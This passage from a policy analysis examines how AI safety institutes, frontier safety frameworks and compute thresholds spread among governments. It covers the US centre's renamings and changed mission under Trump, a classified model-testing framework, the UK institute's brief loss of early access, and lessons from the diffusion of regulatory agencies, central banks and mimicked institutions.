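where h(t) is a country's rate of adoption at time t, h₀(t) is a background rate that all countries share, x is a domestic trait such as the size of the technology industry, and n(t) is the number of the country's close partners that have already adopted the policy. Researchers estimate b and c from the data. If c is 0.7, each additional partner roughly doubles the rate, because exp(0.7) is about 2. A shock that affects everybody, such as the release of ChatGPT, belongs in h₀(t). Researchers count partners instead of all adopters because the worldwide total is the same for every country on a given date, so the model could not distinguish its effect from that of the shock.

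Other studies compare pairs of countries to test whether one government moves towards another's policy, and whether this happens more often when the two trade heavily, share a language or belong to the same organisation.

Twelve institutes founded within three years are too few for either method to be reliable. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten adoptions per explanatory factor, so twelve are enough to test only one. Pairing the countries doesn't solve the problem. Each institute appears in eleven of the 66 pairs, so one unusual country affects a sixth of the data. The list is uncertain too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) also counts a Swiss evaluation body, and Singapore's institute could date from its designation in 2024 or from the founding of the research centre that became it.

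Adding all the countries without an institute would make the sample larger, but the main difficulty would remain: an existing interest in AI could have led governments both to sign the Seoul Statement and to found an institute. Five of the six signatories that had no such body at the time later announced one. Among the far larger number of countries that did not sign, only India, China and perhaps Switzerland announced one. That is a very strong association, but the governments invited to Seoul were mostly rich and already interested in AI.

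Text-reuse methods need fewer countries because they compare passages. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) proposes a five-step scale for rating how similar subsections of American bills are. "Related" subsections share more than half of their text and "partially related" ones less than half, not counting stock legislative phrases. The paper notes that changing a single word can change the policy. These methods can show that a passage came from an earlier document, but not why the drafter wanted it, and they work poorly across languages.

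Process tracing is better suited to a dozen cases. The researcher follows one decision through drafts, minutes and interviews, looking for evidence that fits one explanation and not the others. Its main weakness is that officials may cite a prestigious foreign model to justify a decision they had already made. The internal papers that would show this usually stay closed for years.

### Three studies of similar policies

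The closest quantitative studies are about other kinds of AI policy. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared public registers of the AI systems that governments use. Their data contained 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They reduced the registers' headings to 23 possible fields, such as the system's name, its purpose and how to appeal against its decisions, and measured how much each pair of registers overlapped.

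Their measure, the Jaccard index, is the number of fields two registers share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one register has ten fields, another has eight and they share six, the score is 6/12, or 0.5. The average over 120 pairs was 0.53. Two registers with 12 fields each, chosen at random from the 23, would score about 0.35, so real registers are more alike than random ones. But some of the similarity comes from the task itself, because every register had the system's name and the organisation responsible for it, and a register without these would be nearly useless.

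Das and Guha then tested whether registers that began within two years of each other were more alike. These pairs had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.184). The registers did not clearly group by region either. Das and Guha warn that similarity alone cannot establish borrowing without evidence of a link between adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance or membership of the same professional network.

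Their result is equally weak evidence against copying. The 120 pairs come from only 16 registers. And if a country copied a pioneer's register five years later, the two registers would be similar but far apart in time, which counts against convergence in this test. A study of the institutes would have the same problem, since Germany announced its own more than two and a half years after Britain.

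*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) records the goals, methods and principles in 74 national AI strategies published between 2017 and 2025. Support for research appeared in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68. Human rights appeared as a goal in only 23, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence within convergence" because governments adopt the same general language but differ on the commitments that would give it substance.

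The study is better evidence of similarity than of convergence, which Faveri and Bhasin define as requiring movement from different starting points. If 71 of 74 strategies supported research, almost all must have done so from the beginning. The yearly counts also depend heavily on how many strategies appeared each year (3 in 2017, 18 in 2019). Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this problem and leave the causes of convergence to later research.

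They found that national strategies in Africa closely match the African Union's, and suggest that governments with few AI specialists used the regional strategy as a template. That would make the African Union a shared adviser. But Mauritius and Egypt had national strategies before the Union adopted its own in 2024, so their strategies may also have influenced the Union's.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, asked whether governments that use the same words mean the same things. They searched official texts from the European Union, the United States and China for words that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than they would by chance. On their scale, 0 means no association between two words and 1 means that they always occur together. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.52) and "robustness"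 in the American ones (0.38). In the Chinese texts, the closest word to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.24).

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers regulate different things under one name. The European Union certifies products, the United States manages the reliability of systems, and China protects social order. If so, a shared vocabulary is poor evidence that one government copied another's policy. The American finding has little support, however, because "robustness" appeared in just 15 windows of text in the study's counts. Each window is 15 words long and moves one word at a time, so a single mention is counted about 15 times, and the finding probably depends on one sentence. The other two findings have more support, with about nine mentions of "stability" and 65 of "health" by the same calculation. All three describe official texts, and Guo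 and Zhang accept that practice may differ.

### Did European rules spread through the size of the market?

In her theory of the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that the European Union (EU) can set rules for the world because companies want access to its large market. A company may apply European rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs too much. Foreign governments may then pass similar laws, often with the support of companies that already comply. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law.

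Forecasts for the AI Act were more modest. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a limited Brussels effect, and Almada, in the Network Law Review, also expected the Act to have limited influence. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, later found few imitators. Peru was the exception, with two AI laws that echo the European design, but analysts doubted that it had the means to enforce them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports a similar worry about European-style rules in developing countries, whose economies and enforcement agencies differ from Europe's. When local agencies cannot enforce a law, the poor fit suggests that it was copied.

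Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on what followed. They mapped the rules for general-purpose AI as of 30 July 2026 in the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and more than half of those were in the European Union and Brazil. When governments borrowed a category from the AI Act, it was nearly always "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by their use, such as in hiring or medicine. None had adopted by name the Act's category of general-purpose models, which carries the 10²⁵ threshold and the duties on frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues built their method partly from the AI Act, so they were likely to notice resemblances to it, which makes the lack of imitation more convincing.

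Several bills came closer to the European design, but none had passed by then. One Chilean expert interviewed for the study described the Chilean government's bill as closely modelled on the AI Act. Universities, companies and civil society all opposed it at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Brazil's bill has been before the legislature for more than three years, and the Kenyan and Nigerian bills are also pending. Canada's earlier AI bill lapsed in January 2025. The sample leaves out Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which both passed general AI laws in late 2025. Both laws sort systems by risk, so the high-risk part of the Act may have spread further than the mapping suggests.

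South Korea passed a comprehensive law that, like the AI Act, combines a compute threshold with a power to designate models. But its threshold is the American figure of 10²⁶ operations, so Korean officials appear to have borrowed from both the EU and the United States. California's law resembles the European code of practice because both drew on company frameworks, and it took its threshold from the US federal government, so market size explains neither similarity.

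Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, instead describes the AI Act as one approach among several, with governments learning from one another without a fixed leader. This account fits the Korean mixture better, but it is harder to disprove because almost any pattern of partial borrowing would be compatible with it.

European rules could still change what companies do abroad. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments. One is that AI compliance is easy to divide by market, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. The other is that many of the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much. Both are probably right about different duties. OpenAI wrote a separate document for its European and Californian obligations, which supports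 the first argument. But if a developer tests or alters a model before release to satisfy the code, users everywhere benefit.

There is little direct evidence so far. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies' privacy policies still used the GDPR's terms, and that only Mistral, a French developer, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. But privacy policies are unlikely to cover rules on dangerous capabilities, and the study appeared nine months before the AI Office could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. The Brussels effect poorly explains what legislatures have enacted on frontier AI so far, but it is too early to rule out an effect on companies.

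### How strong is the evidence of copying?

The evidence is strong that governments copied the general idea of an institute. Araujo and colleagues say that observers typically attribute the model to Britain, the Seoul Statement described the type of body, and German reports named the British institute as the model. The timing also points to diplomacy. Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India, France and China each announced an institute, or plans for one, within a few weeks of one of the first three AI summits. A shared technical problem would not by itself explain that timing, although governments may have made their plans independently and waited to announce them until other countries would be watching.

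It is much less certain that they copied the lack of legal powers. Schwab and colleagues point out that most of these governments must deal with models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. Such a government has good reason to choose voluntary testing whether or not Britain did so first. Germany had a further reason, because the AI Office already held the relevant powers. The name is better evidence of copying, since nothing about the problem required governments to call the new body an AI safety institute. India kept the name even though its body works largely on other subjects.

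For frontier safety frameworks, the evidence of copying is strongest where governments borrowed from companies or from each other. The Seoul commitments, the European code and the Californian law all adopted the companies' basic method, and New York's governor openly credited California. Among the first three companies, shared advice from METR explains the similarity at least as well as imitation, because METR had proposed the idea before any of them had a policy. Most later companies were keeping a promise they had made at Seoul, so they had a common instruction and did not need to copy Anthropic. The frameworks are public and there are only about a dozen, so researchers could compare their wording, as Memon and colleagues did for schools, to help show which phrases came from Anthropic, METR or the Seoul text.

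The compute threshold of 10²⁶ is the clearest case of copying. American lawmakers repeated the executive order's wording as well as its number. South Korea's use of the figure is slightly weaker evidence. According to the published estimates that Schwab and colleagues used, no Korean developer had trained a model with that much compute by July 2026, so the threshold applied only to foreign models. Korean officials may have copied the number without adapting it, but a government that wanted to spare its own companies would also have chosen a high number.

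There is little sign that the European Union and the United States copied each other's thresholds. They chose different numbers for different purposes, and both could have taken the idea of measuring compute from the same researchers. The idea has not spread widely either. Of the jurisdictions in the mapping, only the European Union and South Korea had written their own compute thresholds into their rules for general-purpose AI.

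## What happened when governments changed course?

A change of government helps test lock-in, because a new leader has little reason to keep a predecessor's policy if dropping it is easy. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 opposed to President Biden's approach to AI. Over the next 22 months, his administration renamed the US centre twice, rewrote its mission and published less of its work, but did not close it. Britain changed its own institute less, but in autumn 2026 it briefly lost the early access to American models that the institute relied on.

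### The order went and the centre stayed

The centre began as a way to carry out Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Trump also told two senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Officials could have used this instruction to close the centre but did not. Congress funded the centre, so it could continue without the order.

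The revocation ended companies' duty to report their largest training runs and safety tests, which was the compulsory part of the American arrangement. The new government left the voluntary part in place.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed inside NIST, the standards agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", although the institute had no power to regulate anyone.

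Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie wrote that the institute's core mission continued under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness.

### The two missions compared

The Commerce Department's November 2023 announcement described the founding mission in a few lines. Lutnick's statement listed six tasks, and the centre's current official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six.

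| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025 and late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Testing | Provide places where researchers can test emerging risks and address known harms | Sign voluntary agreements with developers and test for risks to national security, such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons |
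| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | No task |
| Foreign AI | No task | Assess rival countries' systems, look for hidden backdoors and follow international competition |
| Other agencies | Help the Commerce Department carry out the executive order | Develop and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Other countries | Work with allied institutes, including the British one | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and secure American dominance of standards |

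The second renaming, in 2026, barely changed the list's wording. "SI", for "super intelligence", replaced "AI", and the list no longer names the NIST laboratory that was to help with standards. Nearly all the change in stated purpose dates from June 2025. Neither version of the list uses the word "safety" or mentions loss of human control, which Biden's order had treated as one of three main dangers. The words "such as" still leave room for the centre to test for loss of control.

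Carvao is right about the centre's purpose, which changed from reducing the risks of AI to serving as industry's main point of contact in government. MacKenzie's account of its work is more accurate, because the centre kept testing American models, with their developers' consent, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The turn towards national security had also begun before Trump's return. In November 2024 the centre set up a taskforce of experts from several agencies to study such risks, and the taskforce was still advising it in May 2026.

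### More testing in 2026

By spring 2026 the administration wanted more testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024, and CAISI had since renegotiated their agreements to fit its new instructions. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers could see what the models could do. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

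Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The centre was less stable than the announcement suggested. Its new director, Chris Fall, had replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom officials had reportedly pushed out after four days.

An executive order followed on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for using them.

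Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The decision is up to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects classified systems. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing or approval.

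Biden's order used a published threshold for the number of training operations, so developers could work out before training whether a model would be covered. Trump's order uses a capability threshold based on classified tests, so developers have to ask the government whether a model is covered. The US government adopted this new criterion within 17 months of revoking the old one, so its early choice of compute did not prevent it from switching to a different measure.

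The June order also does not name the US centre. It gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the homeland security department's cyber agency, and the Commerce Department was to be consulted through the head of NIST. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the framework might build on the centre's existing evaluations because so much technical expertise was concentrated there. That may have happened, but a government that depended heavily on the centre would probably have given it a formal role.

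### A framework the public has not seen

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) adds that the review applies only to closed models, whose developers keep control of the weights. This excludes models that anyone can download, including American ones, although developers cannot recall them after release.

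The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. That month the government settled a lawsuit with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project over the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government withheld key documents even after settling. Outsiders therefore cannot check which tests the framework contains, what result would make a model "covered", or what happens afterwards.

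The centre had become less open too. In June, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. The halt was not complete, as the centre later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. If it can publish on Chinese models but not on American ones, its public record will be more detailed about models whose developers did not give it access before release than about the models it knows best.

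There is a reasonable argument for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But the government could publish the framework's procedures and a general verdict on each model without revealing the tests.

### How voluntary was the voluntary system?

Participation in the American scheme is formally voluntary, but several events in 2026 cast doubt on whether it is voluntary in practice. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company did not prefer this as a long-term arrangement. Shortly before, Anthropic had withdrawn access to two of its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a rare directive from the Commerce Department.

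In August the US government began to decide who could use powerful AI models early. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen which organisations could join their early-access programmes. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that the companies now needed official approval for their partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter told CNBC that it was not.

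The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had already described the June order as "voluntary in form". This is the reverse of the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described, because the American government did more than its modest formal structure implied. A company that depends on the same administration for export permission, contracts and goodwill may find it hard to refuse a request, regardless of the order's terms on licensing.

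### A second name and a shorter line to the White House

According to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026), Trump announced at the end of September that the government would officially call artificial intelligence "superintelligence", and in the same remarks he backed self-regulation by the industry. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its new name followed the government's change in vocabulary, and since its tasks stayed the same, the name is poor evidence that its work changed.

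A change in who supervises the centre would matter more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The claim comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics feared political staff might alter or bury findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

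Both outcomes are possible, but the centre was badly placed to resist pressure. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was acting director. The budget was still $10 million a year, unchanged since Congress first funded it and about an eighth of what Britain spent. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. A director with a fixed term and a statutory duty to publish could have cited both when officials asked the centre not to publish.

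### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

The UK institute changed its name before the American one did. In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and work more closely with defence scientists. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

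Excluding bias reversed one of the founding paper's priorities, but the institute's published tests had already left out discrimination, so the new name mostly described what staff were already doing. The institute remained in the same department, kept its voluntary agreements and continued to study loss of human control. Britain's change was therefore smaller than the American one, which also altered the centre's relationship with industry and foreign governments.

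In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also changed its name, replacing "safety" and "institutes" with "measurement, evaluation and science". Its two most prominent members had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The members kept working on testing methods, which were the least controversial thing they had in common.

Most other countries did not follow Britain and the United States, which had introduced the "safety" label and later dropped it. Japan, Canada and South Korea kept the word. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain's change. Germany did not have to choose between "safety" and "security", because the *Sicherheit* in its institute's name means both. If governments had simply been imitating Britain and the United States, more of them should have changed their institutes' names as well.

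### Seventeen days without early access

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the American government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president, and a British official confirmed it. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies".

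The request is consistent with the June order, which gives the American government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get access. If a company plans to release a model 35 days after finishing it and the government uses all 30 days, British testers have only five days before release. Requiring partners to wait can therefore remove most of the value of early access, even if the rule doesn't forbid it.

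Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute and released it only to a group of American organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. According to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the reversal suggested a softer American stance on international safety work, but neither the White House nor the companies explained the decision.

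The 17 days are the time between the two newspaper reports. The actual interruption was probably longer, since Anthropic had held back models before the first report, and companies may have needed time to resume. Even so, it was short, and the institute could continue some of its work, such as testing models with public weights.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. It recommends that the institute do more work that does not depend on access, such as supporting British firms that check AI systems. The interruption also weakens the lesson Germany had drawn from Britain's early access to Mythos. By September it was clear that having a good institute was not enough to guarantee access, because Washington could ask American companies to stop cooperating with it.

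### Easily redirected, or hard to remove?

These events support two opposite readings. One is that the institute model is not locked in at all. In under two years, an administration changed the American centre's name, purpose, openness and lines of authority, as far as is known without new legislation. A single request from Washington then suspended Britain's most valuable privilege.

On the other reading, the core of the model survived under a government that could have abolished it. The centre is still part of NIST, still relies on voluntary agreements, and still tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It has agreements with more developers than it had under Biden.

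The second reading depends on how hostile the new government was to the parts that survived. Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, so voluntary testing was the kind of oversight he could most easily accept. His administration was hostile to regulation and to the language of safety, and it removed both. The centre's lack of powers probably helped it survive, because industry had little reason to want it closed. Companies had asked Congress in 2024 to make the centre permanent, and in 2026 OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money. A body can last because it suits successive governments rather than because they find it too difficult to abandon.

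Other designs were certainly available, as any claim of lock-in requires. The government could have closed the centre and saved $10 million a year, moved all testing to the NSA, or kept the compulsory reporting that Biden had ordered. It tried part of the second option in June 2026. Since it could build a rival process within 60 days, working around the centre cannot have been very hard, although the agencies may have borrowed the centre's staff and methods to do it.

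There is less evidence that Britain and the United States copied each other's changes. Britain dropped "safety" from its AI institute's name in February 2025 and the United States did the same in June, and both turned towards national security. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement on the American change did not cite Britain. Trump's election also gave both governments a reason to change, because "safety" had become an unpopular word in Washington and Britain wanted good relations with the new administration. The timing alone therefore doesn't show whether one government imitated the other.

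Path dependence in Pierson's sense would require that adoption elsewhere had made the American centre harder to abandon, and the evidence for this is weakest. By June 2025 at least eight other governments had founded or designated comparable bodies, yet foreign governments appear in the official list of tasks mainly as sources of unwelcome regulation and competitors in setting standards. The visible sources of persistence are domestic: trained evaluators, experience from more than 40 tests, and agreements that officials could renegotiate instead of starting again. These set-up costs are real but small compared with the NSA's budget.

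The last test is whether a design survives, in practice as well as in name, after the original reasons for choosing it are gone. The American centre lasted more than 22 months after Biden's order ended, and it continued testing. But by then it had new reasons to exist, mainly competition with China and fear of AI-assisted hacking, whereas QWERTY survived without a new purpose. The centre's survival is therefore better evidence that governments can reuse such a body than that they are stuck with it.

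Britain is a harder case. Ignorance and haste no longer explain why its institute lacks powers, and Labour came to office promising binding rules. The institute now has some of the best evaluators in any government, but it still cannot require a company to hand over a model. This looks more like an early choice that has persisted after the reasons for it disappeared. However, most of the leading developers are still American, which makes it harder for Britain to compel access, and the September request added to the difficulty. A British law requiring early access could now leave a company with contradictory instructions from the British and American governments.

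## What happened when other kinds of regulator were copied around the world?

The American government redirected its AI testing centre but did not close it. Other kinds of public body spread around the world decades earlier, and their histories show how often governments redirect an institution without closing it, and what it takes to correct a design that many countries have copied.

### Regulatory agencies: many founded, few closed

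An independent regulatory agency supervises an industry from outside a government ministry, as telecoms and food safety regulators do in many countries. *Regulation in the Age of Globalization* (2006) reports that the number of such agencies rose from 23 in 1986 to 169 in 2002, across 36 countries and seven sectors. Governments created them more readily for economic regulation than for social regulation, where Latin America lagged behind Europe.

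Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín (2011), in *The global diffusion of regulatory agencies*, followed 15 sectors in each of 48 countries from 1966 to 2007. They treated each sector in each country, such as water in Chile, as one case, for a total of 720. They counted a body as a regulatory agency if it was separate from any ministry and focused on regulation, but did not measure how independent it was.

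*Актуално емпирично изследване върху процеса на регулаторната агенцификация в света*, by the Bulgarian economist Атанасов, reports that governments created 4.3 agencies a year until 1989, 22.9 a year from 1990 to 2002, and 7.1 a year after that. By the end of 2007, about 73 per cent of the cases had an agency, ranging from more than 94 per cent in finance to 61 per cent in social regulation. The slowdown therefore began while governments still had many sectors without an agency.

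The number of regulators in the same sector abroad predicted new agencies better than the number in other sectors at home. In the statistical model, a new agency was about 40 times as likely in the sector where agencies were most common as in the one where they were rarest, and about 10 times as likely in the country with the most agencies as in the one with the fewest. These figures compare extremes, so they don't mean that one more agency abroad had a large effect. But they suggest that officials founding an electricity regulator paid more attention to electricity regulators abroad than to their own country's telecoms regulator.

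The influences also changed over time. Before 1990, a country's own experience in other sectors mattered slightly more than the sector's record abroad, and the foreign influence came from trading partners. During the boom, the sector's record became the strongest influence, and shared membership of the European Union or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, replaced trade. After 2003, few of these influences still had a measurable effect. The AI institutes are still new, so the influences behind their early spread may not predict their later spread well.

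Gilardi (2005) found that European governments emulated one another in setting up independent regulators, and that what these regulators symbolised mattered more than the functions they performed. If so, governments should have had little reason to close regulators that produced disappointing results. That is consistent with the work of Jordana and colleagues, who, according to Атанасов, found many mergers, name changes and reorganisations but almost no complete closures in 42 years.

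That is the closest thing to a base rate for the AI institutes, and by comparison the American centre's survival under two new names looks ordinary. But the rate probably understates closures, because the data came mainly from regulators' websites, which a body abolished in the 1970s never had. The researchers used other sources to reduce this bias. The 15 sectors also left out transport, where the United States abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board at the end of 1984 and the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995. Both had lost most of their work because Congress had already deregulated much of what they supervised.

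After the banking crisis of 2008, the United States and Britain replaced particular financial regulators but kept the general design, a specialised agency outside the ministry. The United States abolished its Office of Thrift Supervision and gave most of the work to other regulators, and Britain split its Financial Services Authority into two bodies.

### Central banks: independence in law and in practice

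Governments give central banks independence to solve a problem of trust. In a simple model by the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983), a government's loss in a given year is

π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and b is how much the government values the extra jobs that surprise inflation brings. Whatever people expect, the government does best by setting π equal to b. People know this and expect b, so there is no surprise. If b is 6, the country gets 6 per cent inflation and no extra jobs. Kenneth Rogoff (1985) proposed handing the decision to a central banker who cares less about surprise jobs. If the banker's b is 2, inflation falls to 2 per cent, but only if people believe that ministers will not overrule or dismiss the banker.

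Central bank independence spread quickly in the 1990s. In *Globalization Pressures and the State*, Simone Polillo and Mauro Guillén (2005) studied 71 countries between 1990 and 2000. Countries more exposed to foreign trade, foreign investment and loans from international lenders gave their central banks more independence. The choices of their major trading partners and trade competitors also influenced them. Coercion therefore worked alongside imitation, because a government that needs a loan cannot easily ignore the lender's conditions, a pressure that the founders of the AI institutes did not face.

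Romelli (2021), in *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design*, extended the evidence to 155 countries from 1972 to 2017. Loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were again an important driver of change, as were democratic reforms, the election of nationalist governments, regional convergence and initial reforms towards independence. The effect of initial reforms resembles path dependence, although the same political conditions could have produced both the initial reforms and the later ones.

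According to a summary of this research by the journal Economic Policy, reforms that increased central bank independence followed periods of high inflation but not banking, currency or government debt crises. This is probably because controlling inflation is an independent central bank's purpose, so high inflation suggests a specific reform, while a banking crisis has many possible causes. The summary also reports that inflation and outside pressure mattered more in developing economies, whereas domestic politics and growth mattered more in rich ones.

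Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) compared central banks' legal independence with inflation in 72 countries. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the central bank's governor changed was a better predictor of inflation, because a governor whom the president can replace at will has little independence, even if the law grants it.

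*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and two colleagues, 2008) argues that reform should help most where courts and parliaments restrain politicians moderately. Where restraints are strong, policy is already fairly good and has little room to improve, and where they are very weak, politicians ignore the new law. The paper's data on inflation fitted this pattern. There were also signs that governments which lost control of monetary policy increased their spending instead.

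A government can weaken a regulator's independence in practice while leaving it in law, as happened in Turkey. A 2001 law made the central bank independent, but President Erdoğan dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021 and pressed for low interest rates. Inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022, much of it because of his interventions. After the May 2023 election, he appointed new officials and allowed them to raise the bank's main rate from 8.5 per cent to 50 per cent in less than a year, but he could still reverse the change.

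### Institutions that only look right

In poor countries, the gap between how an institution looks and what it does can be much wider. The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call this isomorphic mimicry, a term that draws on sociology and biology. Some harmless snakes keep predators away by having the colouring of venomous ones. Similarly, a government can gain loans and respectability by setting up an anti-corruption commission that never prosecutes anyone powerful.

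The idea builds on Meyer and Rowan's decoupling, but Andrews and colleagues also try to explain why the condition lasts. Donors can check within a three-year project whether a parliament has passed a law, but not whether officials will apply it ten years later, so they pay for the law. A minister who copies a recognised "best practice" gets the money and can defend the choice if it fails, while one who tries something unfamiliar risks the blame. Everyone involved can report success, so nobody has a strong reason to stop.

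*Building State Capability* (2017) estimates that only eight of 102 historically developing countries had a highly capable state, and that these eight held less than 2 per cent of the group's population. Andrews (2010) found that governments in 31 African countries were better at preparing budgets than at carrying them out, and better at passing financial laws than at following them. Budgets and laws are also what a visiting expert can most easily inspect.

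Copying can do harm as well as waste money. Andrews and colleagues warn of "premature load bearing", in which a new body takes on more than it can do, fails, and discredits the reform as well as itself. An AI institute with 20 staff would run that risk if the law suddenly required it to approve every frontier model.

An experiment in Delhi shows how researchers can detect mimicry. Marianne Bertrand and three colleagues (2007) followed 822 applicants for driving licences. The city had the usual licensing office and official driving test, yet roughly 70 per cent of those who obtained a licence had not taken the test, often because they had paid an agent to arrange the licence. When the researchers gave the new licence holders their own surprise driving test, about 60 per cent could not drive properly.

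The researchers could show that the office was failing because they measured driving ability directly instead of relying on the office's records. Someone could test an AI institute in a similar way, by giving its staff a model with a known dangerous ability and checking whether they find that ability. The number of evaluations an institute has completed does not show whether its staff can do this.

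Andrews and colleagues propose a remedy called problem-driven iterative adaptation. Reformers start from a problem that local people recognise, such as clinics running out of medicine, rather than from a foreign solution. They look for the causes, try small changes, check the results within weeks or months, and adjust. They need a senior official who will protect them when an attempt fails, and enough people across the organisation to keep the changes going. The final institution may resemble a foreign model or be unlike any other.

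This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly case studies, often written by people who took part. Similar efforts may have failed without anyone writing about them, and how many is hard to know. The method also needs fast feedback. A health ministry can count missing medicines every week, but an AI institute may wait years to learn whether it overlooked a danger. And if every country designed tests around its own problems, their results would be harder to compare, though the Network was created largely to make such comparisons possible.

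### Nuclear inspectors and the sites nobody declared

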